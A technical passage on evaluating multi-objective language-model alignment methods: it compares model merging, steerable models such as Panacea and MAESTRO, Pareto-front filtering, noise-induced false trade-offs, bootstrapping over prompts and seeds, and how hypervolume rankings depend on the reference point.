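On average, merged models differed from directly trained ones by 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost, while the nearest trained model differed by 1.06 and 2.32. Merging was therefore much closer on cost and about equally close on reward. These averages exclude the weight of 0.5 because Tsoi and Dönmez also tested a coarser family that already contained a model at that weight. Including it for merging and the nearest trained model lowers merging's average reward gap to 0.90 and leaves the nearest model's at 1.06.

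The figures for the nearest model also depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Every target lay exactly halfway between two trained weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez always chose the lower one. Choosing the higher one would have changed the average gaps from 1.06 and 2.32 to about 2.1 and 0.8. The cost gap would then have been smaller than merging's.

A larger problem is that the directly trained models are a doubtful standard for judging the merged ones. On both reward and cost, the direct model at 0.2 beats the one at 0.1, 0.6 beats 0.7, and 0.8 beats 0.9. At 0.3, the merged model beats the direct one on both scores. A merged model that doesn't match a direct model may therefore be better. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some of the irregularity may be due to chance.

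### Steerable models

RiC needs a rule for turning a preference vector into the target scores in its prompt. According to *ParetoHqD*, any objective whose weight exceeds its equal share gets the highest score in the dataset as its target. With two objectives, the vectors $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.9,0.1)$ therefore both set the helpfulness target to its maximum and differ only in the harmlessness target. *ParetoHqD*, which presents a competing method, argues that this mapping misrepresents users' preferences and spreads the results badly. RiC also needs the range of each reward in advance.

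Panacea, Zhong and colleagues' steerable model, puts the preference vector into the network itself. For each original weight matrix $W_0$ it learns a small correction made of simple components:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j\,\mathbf{u}_j\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}s\,w_i\,\mathbf{u}_{8+i}\mathbf{v}_{8+i}^{\top}$$

In Panacea, the first eight components are the same for every user. Each of the others belongs to one objective, and its strength is the user's weight $w_i$ for that objective times a learned scale $s$, so changing the preference changes only $m$ numbers. Every fixed scale that Zhong and colleagues tried, from 1 down to $10^{-5}$, gave a clearly worse front than the learned one. During training, Panacea draws a random preference vector for each batch and optimises the weighted sum for that vector.

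MO-ODPO, a multi-objective version of direct preference optimization, puts the weights in the prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, the model generates two responses, the reward models score them, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred example for training. Their own method, MAESTRO, uses the same kind of prompt but trains with reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

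### The cost of a point and the fairness of a grid

These methods differ greatly in what they need for one more point on the chart, before any responses are generated and scored.

| Method | Training for $N$ vectors and $M$ objectives | Needed for one more point |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, MODPO | $N$ models | A full training run |
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | $M$ models | A new merge |
| Next-token mixing | $M$ models | New mixing weights, with $M$ models running |
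| Panacea | 1 model | New values for $m$ numbers |
| RiC, MO-ODPO, MAESTRO | 1 model | A new prompt |

A steerable model can easily be tested at 101 preference vectors, while few developers would train 101 separate models. But adding a point to an empirical front can only improve it or leave it unchanged, because the earlier points remain available. Comparing 101 points from one method with eleven from another therefore favors the first method even if the underlying models are equally good. The main comparison should use the same grid for every method, as Lee and colleagues' does. A shared grid hides an advantage of steerable models, their ability to serve preferences between grid points, so a separate plot with a finer grid is also useful.

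A fair comparison between methods requires them to cover the same range of settings as well as use the same number of points. Erdogan trained one update for helpfulness and one for verbosity, then added them to a base model with coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. He tried three sweeps of eleven settings each. In one, the coefficients summed to 1. In the other two, $\lambda_1$ stayed at 1 while $\lambda_2$ rose to 1 in one sweep and to 5 in the other. The same two updates traced a different front in each sweep.

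With ordinary training, sweeping the coefficients up to 5 made some models much less helpful and changed others in sudden jumps. The results changed more smoothly with Erdogan's method, which trains the updates on a linear approximation of the network. These tests used a small model with one billion parameters. Coefficients such as $(1,5)$ are not preference vectors, so a developer would still have to decide which user should get the resulting model.

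### Which points a weighted sum can reach

As the earlier coin-toss example suggested, weighted sums can reach the whole front if an operator can mix policies freely. Mixing makes the set of attainable reward vectors convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose an operator sends each prompt to model $a$ with probability $\alpha$ and to model $b$ otherwise. Splitting the average score according to which model answered gives

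$$\mathbf{J}(\pi')=\alpha\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_a)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_b)$$

Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment. Then, by the supporting hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane can pass through any point on the edge of a convex set with the whole set on one side. At a point on the Pareto front, this hyperplane corresponds to non-negative weights. Scaling them to sum to 1 gives a preference vector for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

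An operator who keeps both models can randomise between them, so they do not need a single model that can represent the mixture. Randomising also provides a baseline for average scores without further training. In Tsoi and Dönmez's results, using the model at weight 1 for 63% of prompts and the model at weight 0 for the rest would give an expected reward of 4.47 and a cost of 7.38. The model they trained at 0.6 has the same reward but a cost of 9.86. Randomising also beats the models at 0.4 and 0.8, but not the one at 0.2.

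The front of these trained models therefore has a dent, but the best possible front may not. Imperfect training, or a mismatch between the training data and the scorers, could also cause a dent.

*ParetoHqD* argues that weighted sums miss points where the Pareto front curves inward, but this concerns selecting individual responses from a dataset. Randomising changes a policy's average score but not the scores of individual responses, so this argument and the convexity proof can both be right. To select responses where the front curves inward, *ParetoHqD* draws a line from the best possible scores in a direction set by the preference vector and picks high-scoring responses close to that line.

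The Tchebycheff method can also reach a dent, by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. In the earlier example with policies at $(1,9)$, $(4,5)$ and $(9,1)$, let the ideal be 9 on both objectives. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 for the middle policy and 4 for each of the others, so the method picks the middle one. Zhong and colleagues found the method less suitable for RLHF, where the ideal score is hard to know. In their two tests with direct preference optimization, it produced slightly smaller hypervolumes than weighted sums.

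### Why even weights give uneven points

Even when every point is reachable, a regular grid of weights may select only a few of them. Suppose the five results of model A in the running example are the only policies available: $(1,9)$, $(3,8)$, $(5,6)$, $(7,4)$ and $(9,1)$. The policy $(1,9)$ has the highest weighted sum when the weight on helpfulness is 0 or 0.25, and $(9,1)$ has the highest when it is 0.75 or 1. At 0.5, the three middle policies tie at 5.5. Five evenly spaced weights therefore select the two extremes and one of the middle points.

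This happens because a weight selects a point by the slope of the front there. Moving from $(1,9)$ to $(3,8)$ gains 2 in helpfulness and loses 1 in harmlessness, which increases the weighted sum once the weight on helpfulness exceeds one third. Moving from $(7,4)$ to $(9,1)$ gains 2 and loses 3, which increases the sum only when that weight exceeds 0.6. All weights below one third therefore select $(1,9)$ and all weights above 0.6 select $(9,1)$, so only about a quarter of the range selects the points in between.

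Das and Dennis found in 1997 that, for weighted sums in general, evenly spread weights give a very unevenly spread set of points, a finding that Lee and colleagues cite. A gap on a chart may therefore come from the grid of weights rather than the training method. To check, a researcher can add weights between the two settings on either side of the gap and see whether new points appear there.

### How the drift penalty moves the points

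The drift penalty also affects the spacing. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which the starting model is equally likely to give. One has rewards $(1,0)$ and the other $(0,1)$. With weight $w$ on the first objective, their weighted rewards are $w$ and $1-w$. The formula for the optimum gives the first response a probability of

$$p=\frac{e^{w/\beta}}{e^{w/\beta}+e^{(1-w)/\beta}}=\sigma\left(\frac{2w-1}{\beta}\right)$$

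The policy's reward vector is $(p,1-p)$.

| Weight $w$ | $p$ at $\beta=1$ | $p$ at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.73 | about 1 |

The stronger penalty produces a short front with almost evenly spaced points. The weaker one produces a front that covers the full range, but its points bunch at the ends and leave two wide gaps. Both cases use the same responses, rewards and grid. All ten points lie on the same line, so no point in either column dominates one in the other. Better-chosen weights would fill the gaps. At $\beta=0.1$, weights of 0.445 and 0.555 give probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.75.

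Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters in the formula, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. This makes published values of $\beta$ hard to compare. Zhong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 after multiplying their reward models' outputs by five, while Lee and colleagues set it to 0.2 with different reward models.

Even within one paper, the same $\beta$ may constrain a specialist and a steerable model differently. A specialist trains with a weight of 1 on its own objective. With two objectives, a steerable model that ignored its preference vector completely would give each an average weight of only 0.5, so the same $\beta$ would constrain it twice as strongly. Lee and colleagues prove this for that extreme case. When they divided $\beta$ by the number of objectives, MAESTRO's fronts improved, but they also raised the limit on total drift,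 which may account for part of the gain.

Decoding can change the spacing again. In the two-response example, sampling reproduces the probabilities in the table. Greedy decoding would always choose the more likely response, so every weight below 0.5 would give $(0,1)$ and every weight above it $(1,0)$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Over many prompts the effect is milder, because the switch happens at a different weight for each prompt. Researchers should still use the same decoding settings for every method and report them, especially since a repetition penalty reversed some of Tsoi and Dönmez's conclusions.

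### Which preferences a steerable model trains on

A steerable model is trained on randomly drawn preference vectors, and their distribution can change the model's front. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on HH-RLHF with three Dirichlet distributions, which generate weights that sum to 1. With parameters $(0.5,0.5)$ most draws fall near the extremes, with $(1,1)$ they are uniform, and with $(5,5)$ they cluster around equal weights.

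The best choice depended on the objectives. Clustering around equal weights worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Drawing more vectors near the extremes widened that front again. Lee and colleagues also report that different settings worked best on the two benchmarks in the MO-ODPO study. When training Panacea, Zhong and colleagues drew the extreme vectors more often so that the model would learn each objective separately.

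This happens partly because training maximises the average weighted reward over the preference vectors drawn, which can be high even when results for rare preferences are poor. Suppose 90% of draws come from one region and 10% from another. A policy with weighted rewards of 6 and 2 in those regions averages 5.6, while one with 5 and 3 averages 4.8. Training therefore favours the first policy, although it does worse on the rarer preferences.

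MAESTRO therefore shifts the distribution during training towards the preference vectors on which the model currently has the lowest weighted reward. It matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, with the larger gain on humor and helpfulness. But a low weighted reward does not always mean that the model needs more training. In the two-response example, the highest possible weighted reward is 1 at either extreme and only 0.5 at equal weights, so MAESTRO would keep drawing balanced preferences even after the model had reached the highest possible reward for them.

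### When a method fails in someone else's hands

Most comparisons rely on researchers rerunning other people's methods, so a poor front can reflect the rerun more than the method. Lee and colleagues had no usable code for MO-ODPO, so they wrote their own version for LLaMA-2-7B. They tried several learning rates, preference distributions and penalty strengths, and put the rewards on a common scale as the original method does. The front still collapsed, and training for up to four epochs moved it outward slightly but did not spread it out.

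The collapse may result from how MO-ODPO labels its examples. If two responses score $(0.8,0.7)$ and $(0.5,0.4)$, the first wins at every preference vector, so the model can't learn from the pair how to follow the weights. If they score $(0.8,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, the first wins only when the weight on the first objective is above about 0.43. The starting model therefore has to produce pairs of the second kind before it can learn to respond to the weights. The original experiments did produce a spread-out front, but they used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all of its parameters, so Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting and not to the method.

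They also found that Bone Soups was sensitive to the mixture its specialists trained on. The front collapsed for some mixtures, including 0.6 to 0.4, which they say the original paper recommends. This may be because mixtures closer to even require larger merging coefficients, which would magnify any flaw in either specialist. For the specialists' training weights to average out to $(1,0)$, mixtures of 0.7 and 0.3 require coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, while mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4 require 3 and −2.

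These reruns come from the developers of a rival method, though some of their choices helped Bone Soups. For the main comparison they used 0.7, which avoided the collapse, and Bone Soups was the strongest of the older methods. They also compared Bone Soups with MAESTRO at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front each time. However, they left out the step in which Bone Soups extrapolates beyond its merged models, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. The overlap is a good reason to distrust the published setting, but tuning the step on separate data would have been fairer to Bone Soups.

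## Building the front from noisy scores

Once every model or setting is ready, turning it into a front takes five steps:

1. Generate responses to the same test prompts at every preference vector on the grid.
2. Score each response on each objective.
3. Average the scores over the prompts, which gives one reward vector per preference vector.
4. Remove every reward vector that another one dominates.
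5. Plot the rest.

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) follows the same order for simulated robots that trade speed against energy. It runs one policy at many preference vectors, drops the dominated results and calculates its measures from the rest.

All methods need to be evaluated on the same prompts, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. Otherwise a method can get a higher average just because its prompts tend to receive higher scores.

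### Removing dominated points

With two objectives, a single pass through a sorted list finds the front. The algorithm sorts the points from highest to lowest helpfulness and breaks ties by putting the point with higher harmlessness first. It keeps the first point, then each later point whose harmlessness is higher than that of every point before it.

This works because a point that dominates another always comes earlier in the list. Every earlier point is at least as helpful, so only harmlessness remains to be checked. Here is the pass for the distinct points of models A and B from the running example:

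| Point | Model | Highest harmlessness so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | A | – | Keep |
| (7, 5) | B | 1 | Keep |
| (7, 4) | A | 5 | Remove |
| (6, 7) | B | 5 | Keep |
| (5, 6) | A | 7 | Remove |
| (4, 8) | B | 7 | Keep |
| (3, 8) | A | 8 | Remove |
| (1, 9) | A | 8 | Keep |

Sorting the $N$ points takes most of the time, which grows in proportion to $N\log N$. The pass also removes exact copies, such as B's second $(4,8)$. Strictly, both copies belong on the front, since neither dominates the other. Dropping one leaves the front's shape unchanged but lowers its number of points.

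*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) describes a widely used alternative for three or more objectives. The algorithm goes through the points one at a time and keeps a list of survivors, the points that no other point has dominated so far. If a survivor dominates the next point, the algorithm discards that point. Otherwise it adds the point to the list and deletes any survivors that the point dominates. The algorithm is slow when a very large sample has many survivors, but five methods at eleven preference vectors give only 55 points, or 1,485 pairs.

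### One front for the dataset or one for each prompt

Averaging scores across prompts before filtering out dominated settings can make a trade-off look more widespread than it is. Suppose a test set contains two prompts, and a model has one setting that answers both and another that refuses both.

| Prompt | Answer everything | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefits of yogurt | (9, 9) | (3, 9) |
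| A dangerous request | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |
| Average | (9, 5) | (2, 9) |

Neither average dominates the other, so both settings are on the front. But only the dangerous request involves a trade-off. On the yogurt question, answering is just as harmless as refusing and far more helpful. A model that answered the yogurt question and refused the dangerous request would average $(5,9)$, which dominates the setting that refuses everything.

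Averaging over prompts can also hide a trade-off. If model X scores $(8,2)$ and $(4,8)$ on two prompts and model Y scores $(4,6)$ and $(6,2)$, neither model dominates the other on either prompt, but X's average, $(6,5)$, dominates Y's, $(5,4)$.

The alternative is to build a front for each prompt. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that design circuits. The model writes several circuits for one specification, and software estimates the power, delay and area of each circuit that works. This suits circuit design because an engineer can look at all the candidates and choose one.

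A chat user usually sees a single answer, so a front made from the best answers to each prompt would include answers the user never sees. It would also rest on individual responses, without averaging out lucky ones. For an assistant, a better compromise is to group the prompts, for example into harmful and harmless requests, and plot a front of average scores for each group.

### How noise creates a trade-off

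Every average score is an estimate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 400 prompts has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{400}=0.1$. New prompts or newly sampled responses would typically move the point by about that much, yet the filter keeps or removes points however small the difference between them.

Suppose ten models behave identically, so they share one true reward vector, and each measured score has an independent error. Sort the models by measured helpfulness. The model in position $k$ survives only if it has the highest harmlessness among the first $k$. Each of those $k$ models is equally likely to have it, so the probability is $1/k$. The expected number of survivors is

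$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10}\approx 2.93$$

A chart of these models would typically show about three points running from upper left to lower right, as a real trade-off does. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the shape of the error distribution doesn't matter if there are no exact ties. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) uses the same property and gives an expected count that grows like the logarithm of the number of points. For 101 identical models, the expected count would be 5.2.

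More objectives produce more false survivors. With three objectives, the model ranked $k$th on the first survives if no higher-ranked model beats it on both of the others, which has probability $(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k)/k$. Adding these probabilities for seven identical models gives 4.1 survivors on average.

That figure matters for *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which presents a method for combining three objectives during decoding. As evidence for the method, the paper reports that four of its seven configurations are on the Pareto front, compared with two for each of two rival methods. If each count covers only a method's own configurations, seven identical ones with independent errors would put about as many on the front. The scores of the seven configurations also differ by only 0.018 to 0.044 on each objective. The count does not account for standard errors, which are needed to judge whether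 those differences are real.

The points that remain on the front also tend to have scores that are too high. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors. If all ten models truly score $(5,5)$ and the standard error is 0.1, the highest helpfulness score will overstate the true score by about 0.15 on average. The same is true of the highest harmlessness score, so the ends of the false front will average about $(5.15,5)$ and $(5,5.15)$.

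The highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate that setting's true score, and this bias grows as more settings are tested. If 100 settings have equal true scores, the highest measured score is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high. Using four times as many prompts halves the bias. The bias is also smaller when the true scores are far apart, because noise then rarely changes which setting ranks first.

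### When errors are correlated

In practice the errors on two objectives are often related. If a model's sampled responses happen to include more refusals than usual, its measured harmlessness goes up and its helpfulness goes down. For two identical models with normally distributed errors, the probability that neither dominates the other is

$$\frac12-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's errors on the two objectives. The probability is 50% for independent errors and about 73% for a correlation of −0.65, which is close to the rank correlation that Lee and colleagues found between harmlessness and helpfulness. False fronts are therefore likely to be larger for the very objectives that researchers expect to conflict.

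At a correlation of −1, all ten identical models stay on the front and form a descending straight line. At +1, only one stays, but its scores are too high on both objectives. For large samples, Chen and colleagues report that the number of points on the front grows on the order of $\sqrt n$ when two coordinates are roughly negatively dependent and $\log n$ when they are roughly independent. Real solutions showed a similar pattern in the test problems of *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), where the number of Pareto-optimal solutions fell as the correlation between objectives rose.

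Correlation between models is helpful. A hard batch of prompts lowers every model's average, which shifts the whole front but leaves the comparisons unchanged if all the models lose the same amount. What matters is the error in the difference between two models. If each model's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two models' scores on the same prompt have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference over $n$ prompts is

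$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=2$ and 400 prompts, this is 0.14 for unrelated scores and 0.06 for a correlation of 0.8.

### Choosing on one set of prompts and reporting on another

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes how noise can make a point that belongs on the front appear dominated, or make a dominated point appear to belong there. Even if the front contains the right points, someone choosing from it may pick the one with the best measured score for their preferences when another has a better true score.

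Branke shows that noise alone can make a set of solutions look better on an ordinary quality measure. He took a fixed set of solutions with known true costs and added random errors of increasing size. The measure, called R2, simulates users with different weights and averages the weighted cost of the solution that looks best to each, so lower is better. As the maximum error rose from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 improved from 12.75 to 7.06. Branke's version also has the simulated users choose by measured cost, but it averages the weighted true costs of their choices. It got slightly worse, from 12.96 to 13.41, as it should when larger errors lead users to worse choices.

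Nobody knows a language model's true scores, but researchers can estimate them with a second set of prompts. They choose settings on one set and report scores on the other, so a setting that got lucky on the first is no more likely than any other to get lucky on the second. Lee and colleagues do this when tuning two rival methods, using part of the test data that they leave out of the final evaluation. Without a second measurement, a misleading front can go unnoticed. In simulated physics experiments, *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) obtained reasonable-looking fronts at high noise levels but could not reproduce them by evaluating the same solutions again.

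Some of the chosen points may turn out to be dominated on the second set. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to remove them and report only the rest. A user who had only the first set of scores could have picked one of the removed points, so the remaining front makes the user's options look better than they were. Removing points this way would also make it possible to improve a method's result by submitting as many models as possible and using the test data to select the best.

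One alternative is to calculate two fronts from the test scores of the chosen points. The optimistic front keeps the points that no other chosen point dominates. The pessimistic front keeps the points that don't dominate any other chosen point, so it represents a user who picks badly. The gap between the hypervolumes of the two fronts indicates how well the original selection generalized to the test data.

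To try this out, Feurer and colleagues tuned two kinds of classifier on a dataset of 1,000 credit records, with precision and recall as the objectives. The test columns give the pessimistic and optimistic hypervolumes.

| Configurations tried | Random forest, selection data | Random forest, test data | Linear model, selection data | Linear model, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
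| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

On the selection data, trying more configurations always gave a larger hypervolume. On the test data, going from 200 to 500 lowered the random forest's pessimistic value from 0.606 to 0.572. The two classifiers' ranges then overlapped, so the test data no longer showed which was better. (Feurer and colleagues also call the comparison at 100 inconclusive, but the published ranges there put the random forest ahead.)

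The test set had only 200 records, and Feurer and colleagues chose the dataset partly because its results vary so much. A front measured on thousands of prompts should be more stable. The researchers also left repeated runs to future work, so the table doesn't show how much the results of a second search would have differed.

### Resampling the prompts

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the prompts in the test set. The researcher draws an equally long list of prompts at random from the original ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates every model's averages on that list from the existing scores and filters out the dominated points again. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the researcher can report how often each point stayed on the front, or how often one method had a larger hypervolume than another.

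Every model must use the same resampled list of prompts, since separate lists would lose the benefit of shared prompts. If the test includes several responses to each prompt, those responses should stay together when prompts are resampled.

In the running example, B dominates A in three cases, but two of them depend on a tie. B's $(7,5)$ ties A's $(7,4)$ on helpfulness, and B's $(4,8)$ ties A's $(3,8)$ on harmlessness. In many redrawn lists, A would score slightly higher on the tied objective, and B would no longer dominate. Only B's $(6,7)$ beats its counterpart, $(5,6)$, by a clear margin on both objectives.

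The bootstrap does not correct the upward bias of the front. Resampling prompts adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so the resampled fronts tend to lie slightly outside the measured front, which itself tends to lie outside the true one. The bootstrap also does not measure how the models would have turned out if training had gone differently.

### Combining several training runs

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data and the responses that the model samples. To measure its effect, researchers repeat the whole process with different random seeds. They then have several fronts for one method and must decide how to combine them. This made-up example has three runs of a method at two preference vectors, with hypervolume measured from $(0,0)$:

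| Run | Front | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8), (7, 4) | 40 |
| 2 | (4, 6), (8, 5) | 44 |
| 3 | (5, 7), (6, 3) | 38 |
| All runs pooled | (3, 8), (5, 7), (8, 5) | 53 |

Pooling the points from all runs before filtering overstates the method's performance. The pooled front takes the best point from each run and has a hypervolume of 53, while no single run exceeds 44. Adding a run can raise the pooled hypervolume but never lower it, so a method with ten seeds has an advantage over one with three. The pooled front would describe the method fairly only if the developer intended to train three times and keep all the models. Even then, removing the selection bias would require scores from fresh prompts.

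The three hypervolumes average 40.7, which is what a developer who trains once can expect. The spread between runs also shows whether a lead is larger than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues report hypervolumes over five seeds for most of their methods. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO averaged 10.59 (standard deviation 0.22), well ahead of Bone Soups at 9.48 (0.11). On summarisation, MAESTRO averaged 1.478 (0.111) and Bone Soups 1.470 (0.026), so the two are effectively tied. MORLHF is missing from these results, perhaps because five seeds at eleven preference vectors would require 55 training runs.

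An average hypervolume does not show where the runs differ. One run might do well on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, with the same total. Drawing all the fronts on one chart is not enough to show how they vary either, as *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) points out. It uses the empirical attainment function, which gives the share of runs that reach a given pair of scores. For $S$ runs with fronts $F_1,\dots,F_S$, its value at a point $\mathbf{z}$ is

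$$\alpha(\mathbf{z})=\frac1S\,\#\{s:\ \text{some } \mathbf{v}\in F_s \text{ has } v_i\ge z_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

In the example, runs 2 and 3 reach $(5,5)$ but run 1 doesn't, so $\alpha(5,5)=2/3$. The median attainment surface is the edge of the region that at least half of the runs reach. Here its outer corners are $(3,7)$, $(4,6)$, $(5,5)$ and $(7,4)$, well inside the pooled front. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) compares this surface to the median of a single score, and notes that runs can vary widely in one part of the chart and only slightly in another.

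*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides software that draws the median surface with a band around it, for instance between the surfaces that a quarter and three quarters of the runs reach. The tool handles only two objectives, because surfaces for more are hard to interpret. Some corners of a median surface may not correspond to any trained model. In the example, $(4,6)$ and $(7,4)$ are real results, but none of the three runs produced a model at $(3,7)$ or $(5,5)$. The surface therefore describes a method's reliability and shouldn't be read as a list of available models.

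### Drawing the front

The line drawn between the points also affects how people read a chart. A staircase marks the edge of the area that the measured points dominate. Between B's $(4,8)$ and $(6,7)$, it drops from $(4,8)$ to $(4,7)$ and runs across to $(6,7)$. Any point on or below the staircase is no better than a measured model.

A straight line between the same two points passes through $(5,7.5)$, which neither model achieves. An operator could reach that average by choosing at random between the two models for each prompt, but a user with only one of them could not. The choice of line can also reverse a conclusion. A third model at $(5,7.2)$ would lie below the straight line and look worse than B, although neither of B's points dominates it. On a staircase chart it would lie outside B's front, which agrees with the filter. Staircases are therefore the safer default, and anyone who draws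 straight lines should state that they assume random mixing. Smooth curves are harder to justify because they extend beyond the straight lines.

A good chart also shows the dominated points, perhaps as hollow markers. If the researcher fixed the preference grid in advance, the full set of points is free of the bias that comes from selecting the front by score. On Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, many of MAESTRO's points were dominated by others, which a chart of the front alone would have hidden. Labelling each point with its preference vector also lets readers see whether the results move in order as the weights change.

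## Hypervolume and the choice of reference point

Researchers usually sum up a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region that its points dominate. With two objectives this is an area, and with three it is a volume. The region would stretch downward forever without a limit, so the researcher also picks a reference point, a deliberately poor reward vector from which to measure. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2013), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, define it for scores to be maximised as

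$$\mathrm{HV}_{\mathbf r}(S)=\mathrm{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf v\in S}[r_1,v_1]\times\dots\times[r_m,v_m]\right)$$

Each point contributes the box between itself and the reference point $\mathbf r$, and any overlap between boxes counts once. A point below the reference point on any objective contributes nothing.

### Calculating the area in slices

With two objectives, sort the front by helpfulness and cut the region vertically at every point. Each slice is a rectangle as tall as the harmlessness of the point at its right-hand edge. For models A and B from the running example, measured from $(0,0)$, the slices are:

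| Model | Slice of helpfulness | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 1 × 9 | 9 |
| A | 1 to 3 | 2 × 8 | 16 |
| A | 3 to 5 | 2 × 6 | 12 |
| A | 5 to 7 | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| A | 7 to 9 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 to 4 | 4 × 8 | 32 |
| B | 4 to 6 | 2 × 7 | 14 |
| B | 6 to 7 | 1 × 5 | 5 |

Model A has a hypervolume of 47 and model B has 51. Their pooled front has 54, so B covers 7 units of area that A doesn't, all in the middle of the chart. A covers 3 units that B doesn't, in two strips along the edges.

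### Dominance, quality and extent

If one set is better than another by the strict test of Li and colleagues, the worse set's region lies inside the better set's. The better set also has a point that no point in the worse set matches on every objective. If the reference point is below that point on every objective, the point adds area, so the better set has the larger hypervolume.

Few measures always score a dominating set better than the set it dominates, and simple averages do not. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, where lower scores are better, a set that averages 5 on each objective dominates a set that averages 4.

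A larger hypervolume does not imply that a model is better in the strict sense. B has the larger hypervolume, but neither model is better than the other in that sense. B's larger hypervolume shows only that A does not match or beat B everywhere.

Hypervolume also combines the quality of a front and its extent in one number. A could raise its hypervolume from 47 to 52 either by improving its balanced setting from $(5,6)$ to $(6,7)$ or by pushing its most helpful setting from $(9,1)$ to $(14,1)$. The second change would not help anyone who wants a balance. Reporting extent separately helps to distinguish these cases. For example, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) reports hypervolume alongside the number of distinct undominated points and the difference between the highest and lowest average score on each objective.

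Li and colleagues show that hypervolume favors "knees", points where a front bends sharply and a small gain on one objective would require a large loss on another. In their example, a set of two knee points has a hypervolume of 71, while three well-spread points from the same front have 45.5. Hypervolume is therefore not neutral between parts of a front, though its preference for knees suits users who want a sensible compromise.

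### Moving the reference point

Suppose the reference point moves from $(0,0)$ to $(-s,-t)$. Every front gains a strip of width $s$ on the left, as tall as its best harmlessness score, and a strip of depth $t$ along the bottom, as long as its best helpfulness score. The corner adds another $st$:

$$\mathrm{HV}_{(-s,-t)}=\mathrm{HV}_{(0,0)}+s\max_{\mathbf v} v_2+t\max_{\mathbf v} v_1+st$$

If both coordinates of the reference point move away from the fronts by $t$, A's hypervolume becomes $47+18t+t^2$ and B's becomes $51+15t+t^2$. A overtakes B once $3t>4$, or $t>4/3$, even though neither model has changed. A's two edge strips grow with the distance to the reference point, while B's advantage in the middle stays at 7.

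Moving the reference point farther away adds hypervolume that does not depend on the middle of the front. If the reference point is far enough away, the front with the larger sum of per-objective best scores has the larger hypervolume, however poor its other points are.

Whether A leads also depends on which coordinate of the reference point is lowered. If the helpfulness coordinate is $s$ below zero and the harmlessness coordinate is $t$ below zero, A leads whenever $s+2t>4$. Lowering harmlessness alone puts A ahead once it falls below −2, while lowering helpfulness alone does so only below −4. Publishing this boundary lets readers see which reference points put A ahead.

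The formula also works for inward moves, as long as the reference point does not pass any of the points. At $(1,1)$, B leads by 37 to 30 because A's two extreme points no longer contribute anything. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) notes that a front's boundary points contribute nothing when the reference point is at the nadir, the vector of the worst scores on each objective among the front's points, and contribute more and more as the reference point moves away.

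Li and colleagues report a similar reversal when comparing the two end points $(0,5)$ and $(5,0)$ with four points between them, $(1,4)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,1)$. Lower values are better here, so the reference point has high coordinates. With the reference point at $(6,6)$, the four inner points have the larger hypervolume, 19 against 11. At $(11,11)$, the two end points have the larger hypervolume, 96 against 94. For a reference point at $(6+t,6+t)$, the hypervolume is $11+12t+t^2$ for the end points and $19+10t+t^2$ for the inner points, so the two sets tie at $(10,10)$ and the end points rank higher beyond it.

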